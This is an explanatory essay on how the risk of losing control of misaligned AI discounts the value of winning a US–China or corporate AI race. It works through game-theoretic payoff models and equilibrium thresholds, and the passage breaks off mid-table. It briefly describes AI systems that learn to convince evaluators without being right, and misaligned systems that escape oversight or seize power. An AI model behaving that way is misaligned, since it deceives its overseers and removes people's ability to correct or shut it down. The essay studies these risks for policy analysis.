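# Misalignment risk as a discount on the expected value of winning an AI race

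## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build AI powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. People usually mean a race between the United States and China, and among the few companies in each that train the most capable models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea took hold in America. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build such AI first, and President Donald Trump now proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up.

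That picture assumes that whoever builds the system will control it, which critics of racing say is not a safe assumption. If the winner might lose control of the system, winning is worth less than it seems and there is less reason to hurry. The uncontrolled system could harm the winner along with the loser. In one of the four ways that *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says a race to superintelligence can end, developers on both sides find their systems harder and harder to control, until "AI wins the race".

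### The systems and the danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is far more capable AI, which could follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

In a race, the system's label matters less than whether the system decides the outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Capabilities would have to advance too fast for rivals' own projects to keep pace, and the system would have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If either condition fails, the winner may get little more than a head start. The prize, W, is what a state or company gains if it builds the decisive system first and keeps control of it. The value of losing, L, is what a competitor has left if its rival does so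 instead.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes two ways training can go wrong. First, the goal developers reward may be a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

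Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly, so a chatbot that misbehaves until its owner switches it off does not count. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly defines it as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

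Misalignment makes this outcome more likely, but people could also lose control in other ways, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. Somebody might order a system to escape oversight, or a society might come to rely on AI for so many decisions that it cannot take them back. In the debate about racing, "misalignment risk" usually means the risk of losing control, and p is the probability that whoever wins the race loses control of its system. Nobody has a way to measure p. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think even human extinction is possible.

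### The expected value of building alone

Leave rivals aside for a moment and suppose that an actor is certain to succeed in building the system. With probability 1 − p it keeps control and collects W. With probability p it loses control and suffers the shared catastrophe, D. This is the harm from loss of control, written as a positive number, and it falls on winner and loser alike. The expected value of building is then

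(1 − p)W − pD

Set the prize at 100 and the catastrophe at 900, so that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Risk of losing control (p) | What remains of the prize, (1 − p)W | Expected loss from catastrophe, pD | Expected value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | −100 |

The discount is 100 minus the value in the last column, and it has two parts. The risk lowers the expected prize, because an actor that loses control gets nothing, and the term pD subtracts the expected loss from a catastrophe. With these numbers, pD accounts for most of the discount. At a risk of 5 percent, it makes up 45 of the 50 points, and the smaller expected prize makes up the other 5. Without D, the expected value at a risk of 20 percent would still be 80, so a decision-maker who thinks of loss of control as just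 a failed project will apply a discount and keep racing.

The expected value reaches zero when p equals W/(W + D), which is 10 percent here. This break-even risk would be 50 percent if the catastrophe were only as bad as the prize is good, and 1 percent if it were 99 times as bad. Two people who agree on the odds of losing control can therefore still disagree about whether the system is worth building, if they differ on how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the prize.

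*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats a ratio of nine to one as conservative and 99 to one as plausible, on the grounds that the catastrophe means the complete loss of humanity's future and probably extinction. A reader replied that the prize could be just as large for someone who counts everything a controlled superintelligence might achieve with the resources of the reachable universe. The reader also noted that a leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat ageing has a personal reason to want it soon. This dispute is partly about values, so better forecasts of p will not settle it.

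In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the cost of losing control exceed the benefit of a safe win. An influential earlier model did not allow this, and they argue that under such a limit, losing control can never count as worse than subordination to a rival.

The prize and the catastrophe are also hard to separate. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to overwhelm the militaries of great powers would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The sudden leap in capability that would make the advantage decisive would also leave little time to develop methods of control, which raises p. Anyone who justifies a race by the size of W therefore has reason to raise their estimates of D and p as well. This reasoning fits a military prize better than a commercial one. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, wrote in Time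 in 2023 that the payoffs for a player in the race can differ from the payoffs for society. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, she wrote, but investors and researchers seeking fame and fortune might care a lot.

### Two comparisons

Deciding what to do requires comparing an expected value, whether 50 or −100, with what would happen otherwise. In a race, there are two possible alternatives.

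One comparison is between building the system and nobody building it. If nobody builds it, there is no prize and no catastrophe, so that alternative is worth roughly zero. On the numbers above, an actor should build at a risk of 5 percent and hold off at 20 percent. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman reason this way in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), where they say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. They want every leading laboratory to make the same commitment, so their alternative is a world without the system.

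The other comparison is between building and staying out when a rival is building. Staying out no longer keeps the actor safe, because the rival may lose control too, and the catastrophe would reach those who had stayed out. If the rival keeps control, the actor is left with L. Some Cold War Americans thought that kind of defeat was worse than death ("Better dead than Red"), and Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race could come to think the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

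Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the system, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival ranks those two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds to face the lower risk, knowing that it is gambling with human survival. If China were certain to refrain whenever the United States did, holding back would reduce the risk from 10 percent to zero, and the United States would hold back even though its view of the technology had not changed.

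The force of the argument depends on which options a decision-maker is comparing, and people on opposite sides of the debate often compare different ones. Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, says deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". Ash is imagining a rival that builds in secret and keeps control of the result. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, also weighs the risk of losing control against the risk of losing the lead, but asks about pacing, a milder step than stopping. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories spend on research. Pacing is meant to keep progress from outrunning people's ability to stay in control.

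Roussel and colleagues calculate separate thresholds for a rival that pauses and a rival that races. Formal models differ on how much of the discount remains when a rival is racing, and in some of them the catastrophe no longer affects the decision.

### Equilibria and two kinds of game

Game theory provides terms for situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with your payoff first and your friend's second.

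| | Friend goes to your favourite | Friend goes to their own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to your favourite** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **You go to your friend's favourite** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both outcomes in which the friends meet are equilibria, since anyone who leaves ends up alone. An equilibrium is only an outcome that would last once the friends had reached it, so knowing the equilibria isn't enough to predict which shop they will choose.

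In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the building of nuclear weapons as its example. Building costs 1, and if only one side builds, it takes 2 from the other. If both build, each spends 1 and gains nothing.

| | Other side refrains | Other side builds |
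|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Build** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building yields 1 instead of 0 if the other side refrains, and −1 instead of −2 if the other side also builds. Both sides therefore build and get −1 each, though they would have got 0 each if both had refrained. This is the only equilibrium, and a promise to refrain does not change it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

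In a coordination game, by contrast, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. Some authors call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The same post finds this pattern in the *use* of nuclear weapons. It assumes that either side can retaliate after an attack, but that striking first can weaken the retaliation.

| | Other side refrains | Other side strikes |
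|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **Strike** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Neither side gains by attacking one that will hold its fire, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that is attacked gets −4 if it attacks too and −5 if it holds its fire. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but to maintain it, each must be confident that the other will hold its fire.

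Defenders of racing usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a coordination game, largely because of the discount for misalignment risk. If loss of control is likely enough and bad enough, a side whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. If they are right, a treaty mainly has to assure each side that the other will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would also have to remove the incentive to cheat.

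### First-mover incentives in a crisis

The first-mover incentive is the expected gain from building or deploying before a rival rather than waiting. Such incentives matter most in a crisis. In the last table, neither side wants a war, but a side convinced that the other is about to strike does better to strike at once. The other side can anticipate this, so it has a reason to strike even sooner. Preemption is acting early only because a rival would otherwise act first. A crisis is stable when neither side gains much by going first. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to seek this kind of stability by giving priority to weapons that could survive a first strike.

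An AI race could create pressure to act first in two ways. A developer that expects its rival to deploy next month has a reason to deploy a poorly tested system now. A state that is falling behind may also want to attack the leader's project before it is complete, and Katzke and Futerman name data centres and chip factories as likely targets. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would attack, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to picture one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But they think fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make states quick to attack.

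The discount lowers the expected value of winning, which weakens the reason to deploy early. But a state that expects its rival to lose control of a superintelligence has one more reason to stop the rival's project by force, so taking the risk seriously could make a crisis less stable.

### Three questions for the evidence

For stated values of W, L, D and p, and stated beliefs about the rival, a model can show whether a rational actor should discount the prize and whether the discount is large enough to change what the actor does. A model is not evidence of whether real decision-makers apply such a discount. A president or chief executive may never make the calculation, or may make it and conclude that the rival is the greater danger.

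Shared awareness means that each rival takes the risk of misalignment seriously and knows that the other does too. In a coordination game, this knowledge could give the rivals the confidence in each other that they lack, since a side that fears losing control has less reason to cheat. But one side could also be tempted to race because it expects the other to be careful.

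## One-shot games in which the risk can make restraint stable

A state that fears losing control of a superintelligence may still build one if it expects a rival to build it first. One-shot games, in which each side chooses once without knowing the other's choice, are one way to test whether that fear could hold both sides back. In the games below, a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. They differ in how large the risk has to be and in what a state should do if its rival is racing anyway.

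### A decisive weapon that is hard to control

Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They say loss of control is far more likely if the advantage is decisive than if it is not, but they do not say how likely it is.

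Their argument depends on how fast AI improves. To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to defeat today's armed forces and every other advanced AI system at the time, even if rivals joined forces. A developer with a lead of a few months could have such a system only if a few months of progress made an enormous difference. That might happen if AI systems took over AI research and each generation quickly built a better one. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on a system many times more capable. Researchers would have little time to find new methods, and few resources, because a state in a hurry moves people and money from control research to capabilities.

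A leader might instead pull away slowly and solve these problems as it went. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would give it a decisive advantage. Rivals would see defeat coming well in advance and could steal the leader's work or attack its data centres, and slow advances tend to spread across borders even without theft.

They add that a rival might go to war to stop the project, and that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could use it to stage a coup. Given these dangers, they conclude that both states would rather hold back together than race. They illustrate this trust dilemma, or coordination game, with the payoffs below. Defecting means trying to build superintelligence, and the row player's payoff comes first.

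| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, the state gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by building. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 by building too and 0 by holding back.

Katzke and Futerman explain the obstacle to that trust using work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying without learning its other military secrets. For AI in general this looks hopeless, since civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart and both are widespread. A superintelligence project should be easier to monitor, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part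 of the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

The weak point is the 2 in the table, because Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think that winning alone is worse than mutual restraint but do not calculate it. A decisive advantage raises W as well as p and D, so a state could accept everything they say about the danger and still think winning is worth the risk. Much depends on their premise that states want to survive rather than to dominate. Victory is worth little more than a world in which nobody builds if a state only wants to be safe, but W could be very large if it wants supremacy or the economic rewards. A model can show when the danger outweighs the value of winning only if its payoffs depend on the size of the risk.

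### When acceleration costs more than it gains

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model, developed at the American policy research organisation RAND, in which the payoffs depend on the risk. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Whatever they choose, exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets A, the prize, and the other gets B, the value of losing.

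If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c. This harm corresponds to pD, but it covers misuse of AGI and war between great powers as well as loss of control. Restraint in this model means a slower and safer race to AGI, so it resembles pacing more than a ban.

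The table shows one country's expected payoff for each pair of choices. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pace** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose that the rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B, so the extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the country pays c to get it. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium when

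c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Acceleration adds 20 percentage points to the chance of gaining an extra 80, which is worth 16. The next table compares a shared cost below 16 with one above it.

| One country's payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

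When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of the 60 each would get if both showed restraint. When c is 30, a country that accelerates against a restrained rival gets 46 instead of 60, so neither wants to accelerate alone.

The threshold depends on the gap between the values of winning and losing, so a huge prize does not by itself rule out restraint. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise B from 20 to 60, the threshold would fall from 16 to 8. With B still at 20, the threshold would rise to 32 if acceleration left the slower country only a 10 percent chance of being first.

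The right-hand column of the payoff table shows the limits of this result. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 16 points however large c is. A mutual race therefore remains stable even when c is large enough to make mutual restraint stable too. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full loss. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if catastrophe were more likely with two accelerating countries than with one.

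They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let r be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. For countries that pick one pace and stick to it, restraint is stable if

((1 − r)/r) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < the interim return from mutual restraint − the interim return from accelerating alone

With c at 10, the expression in square brackets equals 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the payoff from restraint has to be only 0.67 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 6 higher. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, and it is not at all clear that the slower pace would have the higher payoff in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does.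 If AGI is distant enough and each country can detect the other's acceleration, that threat can sustain restraint as long as both get higher payoffs from a mutual slow pace than from a mutual fast one.

Abraham and colleagues show that the United States and China would be in a prisoner's dilemma if both judged the first-mover advantage to be greater than the risk. Despite the title of their work, they do not show that the two countries are in one, and they give no figures for the advantage or the risk.

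### The threshold when restraint means that nobody builds

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted in August 2026, uses a similar structure, but restraint is stricter and means not building superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If only one side builds, it is certain to get there first, and its expected payoff is the same as for an actor with no rival. If it keeps control, it gains W and the other side loses the same amount, so L equals −W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the expected catastrophe. The table again uses a prize of 100 and a catastrophe of 900.

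| One side's payoff | Formula | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − p)W − pD | 50 | −100 |
| Its rival builds alone | −(1 − p)W − pD | −140 | −260 |
| Both build | −pD | −45 | −180 |

Mutual restraint is stable when building alone is worth less than nothing, that is, when (1 − p)W is smaller than pD. Rearranging gives

p > W/(W + D)

This threshold equals the break-even risk for an actor with no rival, which is 10 percent with these numbers, because a side whose rival holds back faces no competition. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a coordination game above it.

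L does not appear in the formula because a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause is not at risk of losing, since nobody else is building. How terrible it would be to lose, which people who defend racing often emphasize, therefore does not affect that decision. Hunter Ash's figure of more than 50 percent would be about right only if the catastrophe were no worse than the prize is good. Ash's real fear is a rival that builds in secret and keeps control, which belongs in the row where the rival builds alone. If that outcome is worse, a pause requires more trust, but neither side gains a reason to break a pause that it believes the other is keeping.

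The table also shows why the discount may fail to prevent a race. At a risk of 20 percent, a side that expects its rival to build gets −180 by building too and −260 by staying out. The difference is (1 − p)W, which is positive for any risk short of certainty. As in RAND's model, the catastrophe threatens both sides whether or not the second one builds, so the expected loss from it cancels out of the comparison. Two governments could therefore agree that a race would be disastrous for both, and each could still be right to race if it expected the other to build.

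This conclusion assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence would prevent or defeat any later one. In a reply to a reader, the post's author drops the assumption and notes that each side may then prefer to hold back whatever its rival does. To extend the table to this case, suppose that each system built has its own risk p of escaping control, and that one escape is enough for a catastrophe. A side that joins a racing rival still gains (1 − p)W, but it adds p(1 − p)D to the expected damage. Joining is no longer worthwhile once p exceeds W/D, which is about 11 percent with these numbers. At a risk of 20 percent, joining gives −324, while staying out still gives −260.

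So the case for racing against a rival that is already racing depends partly on the technical question of whether a second project adds to the danger or only changes who is likely to cause it.

### A lone pause that pays

Roussel and colleagues find another way a state could gain by pausing while its rival races. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, a risk it avoids if it wins after pausing. A pause here is a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible, so a state that pauses may still build superintelligence first. If both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely.

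The prize is fixed at 1, and D is a multiple of it. Roussel and colleagues use W for the winner's advantage, which is 1 − L in the notation here. Their case of W = 1 is therefore a winner-takes-all race, with L = 0.

When both states follow the same policy, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures uncertainty. If σ is small, a slight lead almost settles the race. If it is large, the laggard has a real chance. At parity each state wins half the time.

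Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by g = e^(p/σ). When p is 0.15 and σ is 0.1, g is about 4.5. If the two states are otherwise evenly matched, the one that races then wins 82 percent of the time and the one that pauses wins 18 percent.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad loss of control must be before a state prefers to pause. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy, their two thresholds come to this:

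- If the rival pauses, pausing is better when D > (1 − L)(1 − 1/g)q/p − 1
- If the rival races, pausing is better when D > (1 − p)(1 − L)(g − 1)q/p − 1

At parity, q is 0.5. With L at zero and σ at 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. The table shows a state's payoffs for one value of D in each of the three ranges, with the prize scaled to 100.

| One state's payoff | D = 100 | D = 500 | D = 1,200 |
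|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 57.2 | 8.2 | −77.7 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 6.0 | −43.1 | −128.9 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −32.5 | −137.5 |

If a catastrophe's harm only equals the prize's value, each state races whatever the other does. If the harm is five times the prize's value, each prefers to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust. If it is twelve times the prize's value, each does better by pausing even if its rival races.

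If two evenly matched states both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent and each state has a 42.5 percent chance of a safe victory. If one pauses, it still wins about 18.2 percent of the time, and those wins are safe, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12.3 percent. The pause therefore lowers that state's chance of a safe victory by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 points. Pausing is worthwhile if catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

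Pausing alone can benefit a state only if it still has some chance of winning. If it had none, the rival would always win and the risk would be 15 percent whatever the state did.

A mutual pause is also stable here with a less severe catastrophe than the LessWrong post requires. At a 15 percent risk, the post's rule, p > W/(W + D), requires a catastrophe at least 5.7 times as bad as the prize is good, compared with 1.6 times for Roussel and colleagues. Their threshold is lower because they give two states that hold back an even chance each of safely winning the whole prize later, whereas the post gives them nothing. The lower figure is more relevant if a pause would lead to safe superintelligence, and the higher one if it would mean forgoing superintelligence.

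### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "strategic worlds", and the parity example contains three of them. They call the one in which both states race Preemption, although in this example each state would race even if it knew its rival would pause. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

The last world, Subversion, appears when one state is clearly ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time when both states follow the same policy. It has little to gain from speed, so it pauses regardless of what the laggard does once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as the prize is good. The laggard has much more to gain, so it races against a paused frontrunner until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Above 3.6 both pause without needing to trust each other, because the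 laggard can predict that the frontrunner will pause out of self-interest.

The thresholds are very sensitive to σ, which nobody knows how to measure. At parity, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Halving it to 0.05 raises them to about 2.2 and 53, so a state would hardly ever pause alone. σ captures how far luck, rather than a lead, decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. If the loser of the race keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds with σ at 0.1 fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

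Roussel and colleagues base their assumed risk of 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent, while in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. The model uses the risk that racing adds compared with pausing, which none of these figures measures. The assumed risk also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, since g is e^(p/σ). If the risk doubles to 30 percent, the first threshold falls to about 0.6, which makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. But the second rises to about 21, so a greater risk can make a state less willing to pause alone, because it would fall much further behind.

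Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They claim that it grows as governments come to see loss of control as more harmful, and that governments' beliefs about the harm matter more than the actual harm.

### Changing the payoffs one argument at a time

Some arguments against racing use no formulas. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by starting with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume and revising them three times. Their argument depends only on how the payoffs are ranked.

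| One state's payoff | Advocate of racing | With the dangers of a race | With a less certain prize | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system could seize power, people could misuse a well-aligned one, a state could start a war to stop its rival's project, or society could hand over decisions to AI until nobody could take them back. Better alignment methods would deal only with the first of these. The others need laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take more time than a race allows.

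Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would also hold back alignment research. Advocates of racing reply that alignment researchers need more capable systems to study, so faster progress helps them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level before more capable ones replace them. Less safety work is therefore done by the time any given level arrives. Much of that work also consists of testing systems for danger, and a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer who can't stop without losing the race.

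The second revision lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. A state might need to be many levels of capability ahead, not just one. Rivals could close the gap by stealing the trained model, and companies are far from able to stop a determined government from doing so. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the data centres. A sudden acceleration of AI research might create a big enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage.

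The third revision raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that hold back could agree on safety standards and work together on control methods and defences against misuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure about deterrence, in which each state threatens to disable any project that goes too far. Deterrence might gain time, but if cyberattacks stopped working, it would depend on the threat of missiles.

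Misalignment has little effect on the incentive to race in these tables. After the first revision, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but a state still never does worse by racing. The game becomes a coordination game only when the benefits of cooperation are added. Misalignment has so little effect partly because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers only when both states race, although a state that races alone can lose control too. They also set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If the first revision had lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, restraint would have been stable from then on.

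They decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They argue that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and that a state that races may provoke the competition it feared.

### What one simultaneous choice leaves out

A one-shot game cannot capture that last argument, because neither side can react to the other. Real governments can watch each other and change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, pausing would make sense only until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from moving first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, thinks this incentive to move first would wreck any agreement. Near superintelligence, a small lead could quickly become decisive, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement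 and would fear that the other was about to.

Adding time to a model does not necessarily favor restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each intensifies the competition. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including a risk of catastrophe that builds up over time.

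Treating a state as a single actor may be an even bigger simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president plays a four-year electoral game as well as an international one, and may take decisions that are good for the party and bad for the country. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the companies in their countries. If governments do not, each company makes its own choice and has domestic rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model such a market and find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only in markets below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A government could therefore apply the discount correctly and prefer restraint while its companies kept racing. The paper also finds that fewer, larger firms or binding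 commitments can help in some circumstances.

More competitors may also make agreement between states harder. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be stable under a narrower range of conditions as more countries become able to build superintelligence. They cite earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

The most common political objection to a pause is that it would give China the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised this objection in October 2025 against a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion toward superintelligence and warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

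Most of these models support the critics on a unilateral pause. In RAND's model and in the LessWrong post, if China is sure to race, the United States should race too, however bad the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues find an exception, but at parity it requires a catastrophe almost nine times as bad as the prize is good. These results don't count against a pause that both countries keep. To object to that, a critic has to argue that China would race even if the United States stopped, which would mean that China thinks loss of control is unlikely or not much worse than defeat. One company's investment plan is weak evidence of whether the Chinese government believes either of these things.

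Aschenbrenner makes a better argument, that a government worried enough about AI to fear losing control of it would also fear falling behind for good. Its fear of the technology and its desire for it would grow together, and the desire might grow faster. Katzke and Futerman agree that the two are linked but draw the opposite conclusion, because the most powerful systems would also be the hardest to control. The two sides disagree about whether p and D rise enough to offset the rise in W, and neither has numbers for that.

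How much a pause would reduce the frontrunner's chance of winning also depends on the size of its lead. In one example, a frontrunner that would otherwise win 88 percent of the time still wins 62 percent of the time if it pauses and the laggard races. That is a large drop, but the frontrunner remains the favorite. This result assumes that racing closes only three quarters of the gap. If racing could more than close the gap, the critics would be right that a frontrunner that pauses gives its lead away.

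## Races over time and whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

Economists have also modelled races in which each side decides when to act, and they disagree about whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe would slow the race. In one model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a state deploys its system. In another, two profit-seeking firms will not keep racing if the risk is high enough.

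### Why the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, makes the argument for cancellation. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them, the leader, deploys it. The leader pays a cost, I. Its system is misaligned with probability p, and misalignment always leads to a catastrophe in which each state loses D. An aligned system produces value W. The other state, the follower, gets a share S of this value, and the leader gets the rest. Tan expects S to be close to zero because the first state with AGI would dominate the other economically and militarily.

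The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)(1 − p)W − pD − I
- Follower: S(1 − p)W − pD

Both states lose pD, so this term drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)(1 − p)W exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose I is 1, the system has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, and an aligned system is worth 8 to the leader and nothing to the follower. If D is 10, the leader expects −2 and the follower −5. If D is 100, they expect −47 and −50. Leading is better by 3 in both cases, so a state that expects its rival to deploy makes the same decision in each.

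Tan uses these payoffs to work out how valuable the system must be before a state deploys it:

- At the preemption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)), leading becomes better than following.
- At the survival threshold, (I + pD)/((1 − S)(1 − p)), the leader's own expected payoff becomes positive.
- At the social threshold, (I + 2pD)/(1 − p), the two states' combined payoff becomes positive. It counts D twice because both states suffer the catastrophe.

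The table keeps I at 1 and S at zero.

| | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 10, 50% chance of alignment | 2 | 12 | 22 |
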